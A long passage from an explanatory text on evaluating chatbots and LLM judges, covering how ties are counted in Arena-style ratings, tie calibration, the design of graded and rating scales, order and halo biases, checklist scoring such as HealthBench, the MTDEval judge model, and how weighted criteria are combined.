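| 10 and 1 | 0.83, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.71, 0.07, 0.22 |

Edwards objects that, with only two players, Davidson's model estimates their relative strength as wins divided by losses and ignores ties. The two chess records above give ratios of 2 and 4, although the players' scores are the same. Edwards prefers to estimate the strengths first, in a way that agrees with counting a tie as half a win, and then estimate how often players tie. But if every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks the players in the same order as their half-win totals, so the objection then concerns the size of the gaps between their estimated strengths.

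The way ties are counted can change the size of a research finding. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether one Bradley-Terry score per model predicts how closely related models do against each other. For example, results against other models implied that Llama 3 70B would win 60.3% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7%. With ties dropped, votes between versions of the same model were as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry model would predict for a gap 37% larger than the one between their scores. That figure fell to 21% with Davidson's model and 19% with ties counted as half wins. The effect appeared under all three rules, but dropping ties made it look almost twice as large.

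### Do ties show that two systems are equal?

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both assume that ties become more likely as two systems get closer in strength. Tang and colleagues tested whether this holds on Arena. Their three datasets contained 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that interpret images.

Tang and colleagues first tried four ways of updating the systems' scores after each vote: Elo, a step-by-step version of Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 (a chess method that also tracks how uncertain each score is) and TrueSkill (which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live). Each method went through the votes in order, predicting a win, loss or tie from the current scores and then updating the scores. They then repeated the test with the methods still predicting ties but not updating the scores after them.

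Ignoring ties made the predictions slightly more accurate. The average improvement, as a percentage of the original accuracy, was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For example, Elo's accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the gain didn't come from using less data. Ignoring ties also made the methods better at predicting ties.

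Elo's formula suggests why. If A has 1200 points and B has 1000, A's expected result is 0.76. With a step size of 32, A loses 32 × (0.76 − 0.5), or about 8 points, for a tie. That makes sense in chess, where drawing with a much stronger player is an achievement. But if both chatbots are asked for the capital of France, they will almost certainly both answer correctly and tie, and A will still lose points.

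To check this explanation, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 of the text comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of other comparisons ended in a tie, a risk ratio of 1.37 would mean that 48% of comparisons on the easiest prompts did. Most other levels of difficulty and subjectivity made no clear difference, though the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties. The gap between the two systems' scores hardly mattered, except that the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps had noticeably fewer ties, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

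These results are evidence against treating every tie as a sign of equal strength, but they don't show that ties are useless. A rating method that accounted for the prompt could leave out ties on easy questions and still count those on hard ones. The gains were also small, and the largest was for Elo, which Arena no longer uses. The evidence about prompts is weaker still, because it relies on GPT-4.1's labels for which prompts are easy or objective, and people might label them differently. The two risk ratios may also partly reflect the same prompts, since a question like the one about France is both easy and objective.

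In other Arena data, closely matched models do tie more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs but 21.1% among those with the smallest margins, and the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. These rates are far below 30–40%, so the two studies probably count different votes as ties. If Tang and colleagues included "both are bad" votes and the other study didn't, both could be right, because ordinary ties would be more common between closely matched systems, but two systems can both give bad replies however closely matched they are.

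Ties also depend on how similar the replies are. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The difference mostly remained when they compared pairs with similar score gaps. Pairs of models whose answers had more similar wording also tied more often, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43. So two versions of a model may tie often because they write nearly the same reply, even if one is reliably better whenever their replies differ.

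### How do ties change a judge's measured accuracy?

In the first section's invented table of 100 verdicts, the rater and the LLM judge agreed on 67 pairs. Leaving out every pair that either of them called a tie raises agreement from 67% to 87%, or 59 of the remaining 68 pairs. GPT-4's agreement figure on MT-Bench also excludes ties. Forbidding the LLM judge to call ties instead lowers the maximum possible agreement to 80%, because the rater called 20 of the 100 pairs ties.

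Researchers in machine translation met this problem earlier, when they compared automatic scores for translations with scores from human experts. As translation systems improved, more translations had no errors and so received the same human score. In one English-to-German test, 53% of the pairs of translations were tied. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, showed that the usual measures of agreement gave no credit for recognising these ties. Suppose experts give six translations error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic method gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, including all six ties. The second gets only 9 right, because it gives different scores to the four translations that the experts scored equally. But three older versions of Kendall's rank correlation give the second method a perfect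 1.0 and the first 0.78.

Their solution was to count a matching tie as a correct answer:

accuracy = (pairs in the correct order + matching ties) / all pairs

This puts methods with finely graded scores at a disadvantage, because they almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration. A program tries many thresholds, counts any score difference below each one as a tie, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. If a rater calls two replies equal and an LLM judge scores them 7.9 and 8.0, a threshold of 0.2 would make the judge's verdict a tie, and therefore correct.

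Even calibrated accuracy needs a baseline. On the English-to-German data, a method that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%, while the best real method scored 60.5%. The best threshold depends on how many ties the data contain. In the Chinese-to-English data, 23% of pairs were tied in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the threshold from one year didn't work well for the other. Deutsch and colleagues accepted this and set each threshold on the same data they used to compare the methods.

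Tie calibration was soon applied to chatbots. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) used it because human ratings tied on 55.7% of pairs on average. But later work on translation found it unreliable, according to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025). *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes an alternative that correlates the differences between scores, so it needs no threshold for ties. The paper tests such measures on deliberately handicapped scoring methods. One of these methods uses only the original sentence and can't distinguish between its translations, so a good measure should rank it near the bottom.

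Another option is to report results at several thresholds, along with the share of ties at each. *SVGFaith* (2026) does this for automatic judges of computer drawings made from text descriptions. With no threshold, its own scoring method picked the better drawing in 89.8% of pairs. With a threshold of a tenth of the scale, accuracy fell to 74.8%, but only because 21.3% of the pairs became ties, which counted as wrong. The method was right on about 95% of the pairs where it still picked a winner.

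## How is a graded scale designed?

Graded comparisons and ratings both need a scale. Its designer has to choose how many levels it has, what each level means and what number each level counts as. These choices can change the results even when the replies and the judge stay the same.

### How do graded comparisons become numbers?

Arena-Hard and WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, both use five levels. In Arena-Hard, the judge can call either reply "significantly better" or "slightly better" than the other, or call the two "relatively the same". WildBench's strongest verdict is "much better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* has seven levels, because it adds "better" between "slightly better" and "much better".

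HelpSteer3 numbers its levels from −3 to 3. WildBench gives a system 1 point for a much better reply, 0.5 for a slightly better one and 0 for a tie, and subtracts the same amounts for losses. Arena-Hard counts a slight win once and a significant win three times when fitting its Bradley-Terry model. Because these weights differ, the same verdicts can produce opposite results. A system with five slight wins and two significant losses is ahead under WildBench, with a score of 5 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = 0.5, but behind under Arena-Hard, with 5 wins and 2 × 3 = 6 losses.

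Some scales have no middle. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a paper on combining the scores of several LLM judges, offer the judge six verdicts:

| Judge's answer | Verdict | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A is far superior | −3 |
| 1 | A is clearly better | −2 |
| 2 | A is slightly better | −1 |
| 4 | B is slightly better | 1 |
| 5 | B is clearly better | 2 |
| 6 | B is far superior | 3 |

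The judge may not answer 3, which would be a tie, and must choose 2 or 4 when the replies are very close. The scale starts at 0 because LLM judges tend to favour positive numbers, and 3 is subtracted from each score afterwards. Leaving out the tie makes the step from 2 to 4 twice as large as any other, at the point where the replies are most alike. If a judge wavers between these two verdicts, the recorded score changes by two points.

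Zhang and colleagues kept a middle level for ties and explained each level with examples. Their scale runs from 0, when the first reply is much worse, to 4, when it is much better. The sample question asks for a vegan meat substitute with a detailed, funny explanation. The reply "Mushrooms are tasty" loses heavily to one full of facts about flavour, but ties with another that also contains no facts. The judge can answer −1 if it is totally confused, so confusion doesn't count as a tie. They collected ten verdicts on each pair of replies, five in each order. They reversed the scores from the swapped order, so that a 4 became a 0, and averaged all ten.

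### What do rating scales look like?

Ratings commonly run from 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. MT-Bench uses a scale from 1 to 10, and its prompt doesn't describe any of the levels. Zhao and colleagues use all four ranges for different materials and give the judge more guidance. For summaries, they describe every level from 1 to 7 and reserve 7 for those that are both faithful and complete. For research papers, they describe six of the ten levels and let the judge place other papers in between. For simplified sentences, they divide the 0–100 scale into six bands, from "unusable" to "excellent", because describing 101 levels would be impractical. They also tell the judge not to default to 50 or round to multiples of five.

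People can use long scales too. For PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, about 1,500 people from 75 countries held live conversations with 21 language models. Each conversation began with replies from up to four models and continued with the model rated highest. People rated replies by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the dataset records its position as a number from 1 to 100. Because the slider had labels only at its ends, each person had to decide what the positions in between meant.

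### How many levels should a scale have?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score using the intraclass correlation. It equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and it falls if one set is consistently higher, even when both put the items in the same order. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

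On the MT-Bench items, though, the 0–10 scale did best, with 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. This reversal may be due to chance, because only 25 items were from MT-Bench. The experiment is also weaker evidence about the number of levels than it seems, because judges could give fractions such as 3.7 on every scale.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found a small advantage for finer scales. They combined ten models, three prompts and four scales into 120 LLM judges, which rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. With ratings rescaled to 1–7, the average error was 0.44 points for the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 for the two seven-level scales, 1–7 and −3 to 3. The best scale depended on the model. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of the ten models on the seven-level scales but eighth to tenth on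 0–100. Rating single sentences is simpler than rating chatbot replies, so these results may not apply to chatbot replies.

Averages can hide larger changes in individual scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, then converted the scores to a range of 0–100. Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Moves of more than 10 points were more common on tasks that need more judgement, such as assessing writing (19.9%), than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%). Li and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they compared each LLM judge's scores on their three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.95 for the toxicity of statements but 0.74 for MT-Bench.

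Some of the 13 scales were deliberately odd, and one that ran from 0.74 to 1.48 changed 24.0% of the scores by more than 10 points. Switching between ordinary scales also changed scores, with the average on Arena-Hard prompts falling from 97.4 on a 0–5 scale to 93.3 on a 0–10 scale. Part of the change may come from running the judge again. Kim and colleagues report two experiments with the 0.74–1.48 scale, which moved 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores in one and 13.8% in the other.

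These experiments disagree on the best scale length, and the average differences between ordinary scales are mostly small. For empathy, five levels are few enough to describe and still more informative than a yes or no. Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, so an evaluator who changes the scale should score the old replies again.

### How should an evaluator describe the levels?

A description for each level tells judges what to look for. For the quarrel example, an evaluator might describe empathy like this:

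| Score | Empathy of the reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mocks the user's feelings or blames the user for having them |
| 2 | Ignores the user's feelings |
| 3 | Mentions the user's feelings, but only in passing or in stock phrases |
| 4 | Names what the user feels and connects it to what happened |
| 5 | Meets level 4 and also picks up a feeling the user has only hinted at |

Reply A gets a 4 because it acknowledges that the woman is hurt and connects this to her friend's absence on her birthday, but misses any regret she may feel about calling her friend selfish. Reply B gets a 3 because it mentions her hurt only in the text message it drafts. Another judge might give B a 2, since B never addresses her feelings directly. The evaluator can settle this by adding a rule that feelings mentioned only in a drafted message earn a 3. B's useful advice doesn't affect its score, because this scale measures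 only empathy.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much such guidance helps. Two LLM judges scored replies from 1 to 5, first with scoring criteria and a reference answer that deserved a 5, then with one or both missing. The table gives the correlation between their scores and human scores:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
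| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference answer, and both mattered more for the weaker judge. When GPT-4o scored without the criteria but with the reference answer, its repeated scores were as consistent as before (an alpha of 0.909, compared with 0.908), so checking only their consistency would not have revealed the problem.

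Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only levels 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. This could save an evaluator some writing, but the study tested only LLM judges, and people may still need the middle descriptions. In the quarrel example, the descriptions of levels 2, 3 and 4 separate the two replies.

Example replies can make a level's description more concrete. The evaluator might give "I'm sorry you're going through this" as an example of a stock phrase that earns a 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that long prompts with level descriptions and examples raised agreement with people on toxicity from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941. The long prompts made no real difference for sentiment, where agreement was already 0.96. They also included a step-by-step procedure, so it isn't clear how much the examples contributed.

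A reference answer shows the judge what a top-scoring reply looks like. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changes to the reference answer can shift scores, and it recommends using one that deserves full marks. That is simple for a maths problem. For an overall rating of the replies about the quarrel, though, the choice of reference would strongly influence which reply wins, because it would encourage the judge to mark down whichever of A and B resembled the reference less.

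### Does the scale need a middle?

The middle of a scale means a tie in a graded comparison and a moderate amount of the quality in a rating. Removing the tie forces the judge to pick a winner. On a rating scale, judges can misread the middle. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that LLM judges using a −3 to 3 scale rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by an average of 0.31 points on the equivalent 1–7 scale. They think the judges probably took 0 to mean "neutral". A completely harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge who considers it neutral may give it 0, which equals 4 on the 1–7 scale.

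The choice of scale changed toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average, excluding the −3 to 3 scale. Longer prompts that explained the levels also reduced the error. The empathy scale could have the same problem if it went from −2 to 2, because a reply that ignores the woman's feelings might seem neutral and get a 0 when it belongs one level lower. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 keeps the middle level without suggesting that it means "none".

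### Should the judge explain its score first?

Many prompts ask an LLM judge to write an explanation before its score. Yamauchi and colleagues found that explaining first made little difference when GPT-4o had both criteria and a reference answer. The correlation with human scores was 0.666 with explanations and 0.664 without. When GPT-4o had neither, explaining first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Explanations may still be useful because a developer can read them to find out why a reply scored badly.

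Explaining first can also remove useful information. Before an LLM judge outputs a score, it calculates a probability for every score it could give. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. A probability-weighted score is the mean of all the possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. If the judge puts a probability of 0.6 on a score of 4 and 0.4 on a 5, the result is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

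If the judge assigns another reply a probability of 0.7 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 3, its weighted score is 3.7. The most likely score for both replies is 4, so they tie on that measure, but the weighted scores show that the judge favors the first.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score in 120 cases covering four LLM judges. The mean was more accurate in 92 cases. In one case, GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 9 without explaining its ratings. It identified the better reply in 88.0% of pairs with the mean and 84.0% with the most likely score, counting ties as half right.

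Ties explain almost all of that difference. The most likely scores tied in 17% of the pairs, and the mean was higher for the right reply in 72% of those ties. Since a tie earns half credit, breaking ties with the mean adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or about 3.7 percentage points. A longer scale didn't help, because GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs with 99 levels.

After writing an explanation, the judges put more of the probability on a single score, so the mean added less information. When the evaluators used the judges' mean scores, the judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But when the judges had to name a winner without scoring the replies, explaining first usually helped.

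Some providers don't reveal these probabilities, so an evaluator can instead ask for several scores and average them. Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five scores from GPT-4o, which raised the correlation with human scores to 0.666, from 0.635 for the single most likely score. But either kind of mean can hide a split between high and low scores. A judge that puts half the probability on 1 and half on 5 gets a weighted score of 3, even though it gave 3 no probability.

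### Does the order of the levels or criteria matter?

Rating replies one at a time avoids position bias between them, but an LLM judge may still favour a position in the list of score levels it reads. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with five-level scales. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When the judges rated news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31.4% of the time. For most models, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine.

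The order of the levels also affected which reply had the highest average score. The judges scored four replies to each prompt ten times with the levels in their usual order, and ten times with a different order each time. The top reply differed between the two conditions on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the material. Some of these differences may only be broken ties. Ten runs with the same order give nearly identical whole-number scores, so several replies can share first place until a small change separates them.

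Putting several criteria in one prompt creates another order effect. The judges scored the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance together. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by at most 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The average change for each judge was between about 0.2 and 0.5 points.

Xu and colleagues found that telling judges to ignore the order of the levels made almost no difference. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. They also averaged scores over random orders, which improved agreement with people mainly for the most biased judges. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends unusual formats, such as listing the highest level first or labelling the levels with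 letters. Some judges favour the start of a list and others the end, so no fixed order is likely to suit them all.

### What can go wrong with the scores?

Scores often bunch near the top of the scale. On Arena-Hard prompts, Kim and colleagues recorded an average of 97.4 out of 100, which leaves a better system almost no room to score higher. GPT-5-mini scored its own answers, which may have raised the average. An evaluator can spread the scores out by using harder prompts or by making the top level harder to reach. For example, level 5 on the empathy scale requires something that neither reply about the quarrel does.

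People also use the same scale differently. One rater may give three replies scores of 6, 7 and 8, while another gives them 2, 5 and 8. The usual remedy is to standardise each rater's scores:

standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The first rater has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1, which shows that the raters agreed on the order and relative spacing of the replies.

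Standardising discards each rater's average score. This does little harm to a ranking if everyone rated the same replies, but PRISM's participants rated replies in their own conversations. If one participant got worse replies, their low average reflects the models, and standardising removes that information. It also hides whether any reply was good enough, because a rater who found every reply poor and one who found every reply excellent both get an average of 0. If a rater gave every reply the same score, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

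Averaging scores also assumes equal steps between the levels. Suppose one system always gets a 3 for empathy, while another gets a 1 half the time and a 5 half the time. Both average 3. But the step from ignoring someone's feelings to mocking them may be much bigger than the step from a 4 to a 5, which would make the second system worse. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by reporting the share of replies at each level, or by using an ordinal model, which starts from the order of the levels and uses the data to estimate the distances between them.

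### What are best-worst scaling and magnitude estimation?

Language researchers had similar trouble with rating scales before chatbots became common and tried methods with no fixed levels. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best of four replies and D is the worst, those two choices settle every pair except B and C, which is five of the six. Each item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst.

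In 2017, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared a rating scale with best-worst scaling, in which people see a few items, typically four, and pick the highest and the lowest. They asked people how positive or negative words and phrases were, and best-worst scaling gave more repeatable results with the same number of judgements. However, four chatbot replies take much longer to read than four phrases, and the reply picked as best may still be bad.

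In magnitude estimation, the rater compares each item with a reference that has a fixed value, such as 100. A reply that seems twice as good gets 200, and one that seems half as good gets 50. The scale has no upper limit, so scores can't bunch at the top. But raters tend to spread their numbers differently, so researchers usually have to rescale the scores. It is also hard to know what it would mean for one reply to be "twice as empathetic" as another.

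## How are several qualities scored separately and then combined?

Evaluators often judge the same reply on several criteria, because a developer can't learn from an empathy score whether the reply was accurate. They can rate each criterion, count specific behaviours or go through a checklist written for the prompt. If they also want a total score, they have to decide how much each criterion matters.

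### Ratings, behaviour counts and checklists

FED, a dataset from 2020, is an early example of rating each quality separately. Huynh, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, used its 124 conversations to test LLM judges. People had rated single replies on eight qualities, such as relevance and fluency, and whole conversations on ten, such as coherence, consistency and recovery from errors. They also gave overall ratings. This design requires the judge to distinguish similar qualities, such as relevance and correctness. It can also miss detail, because a middling score for consistency doesn't show which reply contradicted an earlier one.

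In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) counted behaviours instead. In their method, ABC-Eval, raters mark whether each reply shows any of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or responding well to the user's emotions. A chatbot's score for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) gives an example with three replies, marked 1, 0, 0 for factual errors and 0, 0, 1 for self-contradiction, so both rates are one in three. Developers can use these rates to see what to fix. The four chatbots that Finch and colleagues tested contradicted common sense in about 15–20% of their replies and ignored the user in about 10%.

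Each decision is only a yes or no, but the rater has to make it for every reply. The counts don't show how serious a problem is, and they miss any problem that isn't on the list. In the quarrel example, a reply that blames the woman for missing her own dinner counts as one contradiction of the user, and so does a reply that misremembers the day of the dinner.

Finch and colleagues also had people rate and compare the conversations on eight qualities. With 32 conversations per chatbot, counting self-contradictions revealed significant differences in five of the six pairs of chatbots. Rating each conversation for consistency revealed differences in two pairs, and comparing conversations for consistency revealed a difference in one. These results may make counting look more sensitive than it is, because a test on shares of replies overstates the evidence if it treats replies from the same conversation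 as independent.

OpenAI's HealthBench uses a checklist for each conversation. It covers 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the more than 48,000 items. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a separate version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who has to start insulin but is scared of needles:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
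| Tells her how to monitor her safety | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking her doctor about doses | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |

The LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each item, and a program calculates the score:

score = points for all items met / total of the positive points

A reply that meets the first four items and neither of the others gets 22/22, or 1. If it also invents clinical information, it gets (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64. A reply that invents nothing but skips safety monitoring and the fear of needles gets 9/22, or 0.41, so under these points it scores lower than the reply that invents clinical information.

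A checklist gives the judge narrow questions, but someone has to write it. *Health-SCORE* (2026) proposes reusable criteria for health conversations because separate lists for every prompt are expensive. A checklist can also miss differences of degree. A reply that mentions needles in passing may get the same 6 points as one that calms the woman's fear.

### How does MTDEval merge several judges?

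Running several LLM judges on every conversation is slow and expensive. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MTDEval, a small model that scores conversations after learning from five larger ones.

The researchers first collected about 11,000 pairs of conversations in which the user's messages were the same but the chatbot's replies differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each pair, answering "A", "B" or "Fair" (a tie) for each of ten criteria and overall. The criteria were accuracy, logic, natural conversation, relevance, personalization, creativity, interactivity, emotion, informativeness and safety. Some of these overlap. For example, the definitions of accuracy and logic both include checking for contradictions, so a single contradiction can count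 against a chatbot twice. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the judges gave consistent verdicts when the order was swapped.

MTDEval gives each conversation a score, f, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(B is better) = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a conversation that leads by 1 point has a 76% chance of being better. This works much like the Bradley-Terry model, except that MTDEval calculates the score from the text, so it can score a conversation it has never seen.

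The five judges sometimes disagree, so MTDEval also estimates how reliable each one is. It gives every judge one probability of choosing B when B is really better and another of choosing A when A is really better. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and picks B, while two judges who are right 60% of the time pick A. The probabilities of getting these three verdicts are:

If B is better: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

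If A is better: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that B is better is now 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though the majority chose A. Training adjusts the scores and the reliabilities together until the judges' verdicts are as probable as possible. It ignores "Fair" verdicts and assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. If all five favored a confident tone, MTDEval would count their agreement as evidence of quality.

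To test MTDEval, the researchers made Daily-MTD, a set of 600 everyday conversations. Ten students chatted with two chatbots, and five language researchers selected the conversations and rated them from 1 to 10. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.66 for MTDEval and 0.69 for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it was 0.59 for MTDEval and 0.71 for GPT-4o. On xDial-IEval, a set of conversations with empathetic chatbots, both correlations were about 0.61.

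For comparisons, they measured how often MTDEval gave the same verdict as people, with and without ties. The table also shows the best result from GPT-4o, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | MTDEval, with ties | Best large model, with ties | MTDEval, without ties | Best large model, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xDial-IEval | 76.7% | 81.3% | 86.1% | 90.1% |
| MT-Bench | 79.0% | 80.9% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
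| Chatbot Arena | 71.2% | 70.2% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Daily-MTD | 65.3% | 68.0% | 81.9% | 80.7% |

Without ties, MTDEval matched or beat the best large model on three of the four tests, but with ties it did so on only one. This may be because it learned nothing from "Fair" verdicts. It calls a tie when two scores differ by less than a cutoff, such as 0.01. Some of its leads are also small. Daily-MTD has 300 pairs, so a lead of 1.3 percentage points is fewer than four pairs. The paper describes the human verdicts on those pairs as majority votes in one place and as derived from the ratings in another, so this test may not be separate from the one on ratings.

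MTDEval also compared the Daily-MTD pairs on each criterion. Its average accuracy was 72.9%, slightly above GPT-4o's 71.3%, but the two differed much more on some individual criteria. MTDEval was much better at judging natural conversation (79.0% against 58.7%) and much worse at judging accuracy (72.3% against 85.7%) and relevance (67.7% against 85.7%). GPT-4o is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who mainly cares about facts, despite its lower average.

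MTDEval rates a conversation in 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for an ordinary chat model of the same size. But it doesn't solve the problem of combining criteria, because Tang, Feng and colleagues trained one model for the overall score and another for the ten criteria.

### Can judges keep the criteria apart?

Separate scores are useful only if judges can tell the qualities apart. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and another group to give the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors and inconsistency with information in the request lowered it much less. A developer who wanted only a higher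 overall score would have more reason to reduce a chatbot's refusals than to correct its facts.

Finch and colleagues had similarly found that, in conversations, measures of factual knowledge predicted overall quality poorly, while emotional understanding and common-sense errors predicted it well. This may be because readers notice common-sense errors immediately but have to look up facts.

Scoring errors separately didn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer factually wrong or self-contradictory, but raters still marked more of both kinds of error in these answers. This is the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression influences the scores for particular qualities.

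Tone misled the raters too. The researchers told some models to write confidently and others to write cautiously, then checked some of the answers themselves. The raters missed more factual errors in confident answers than in cautious ones. A separate score for accuracy is therefore little help if the rater doesn't check the facts.

Newer studies find similar problems in LLM judges. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models judge answers to Arena-Hard prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93. This doesn't prove a halo effect, because a good chatbot may really be better at several things.

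They also tested whether the five scores explained each judge's overall verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. If one general impression had determined both the scores and the verdicts, the scores would have predicted the verdicts well, so the halo effect can't be the only problem. Earlier, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a more mixed pattern in GPT-4o's scores. Its scores for correctness, completeness and style rose and fell together, but its safety scores were only weakly related to the others.

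*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect more directly, though on student essays. It calculated how strongly a judge's scores for different criteria still correlated after allowing for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. For six cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when they scored all the criteria in one request and 0.16 when they scored each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also scores criteria one at a time because of the halo effect, citing research on human raters that goes back to 1920. Separate requests also prevent the order of the criteria from affecting the scores.

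LLM judges may be no more prone to the halo effect than people. On two sets of essays, none of Sunkavalli's LLM judges showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two trained human raters. But an earlier comparison, which used different essays for people and models, had suggested that the effect was stronger in models, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. None of these newer studies repeats the test of how much factual errors lower the overall scores people give.

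### How should the scores be combined?

Take the earlier example of a warm reply that gets the quarrel backwards and a cold one that gets it right. A judge scores both from 1 to 5, and the evaluator uses a weighted average:

total = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × empathy

| Reply | Accuracy | Empathy | Total with w = 0.4 | Total with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 2 | 4 | 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2 | 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 |
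| Cold | 4 | 2 | 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 | 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 |

The warm reply wins if accuracy has a weight of 0.4, the two replies tie at 0.5, and the cold reply wins at 0.6. The judge's scores are the same in all three cases, so more careful judging can't settle which reply is better.

Fixed weights show the evaluator's priorities, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate the total with different weights. But the same weights may not suit every conversation, since empathy matters more when a user describes a quarrel than when they ask about train times. Weights can also give a false impression of how much a quality affects the ranking. If nearly every reply gets a 5 for safety, a weight of 0.4 adds the same 2 points to almost every total, so safety hardly affects the ranking.

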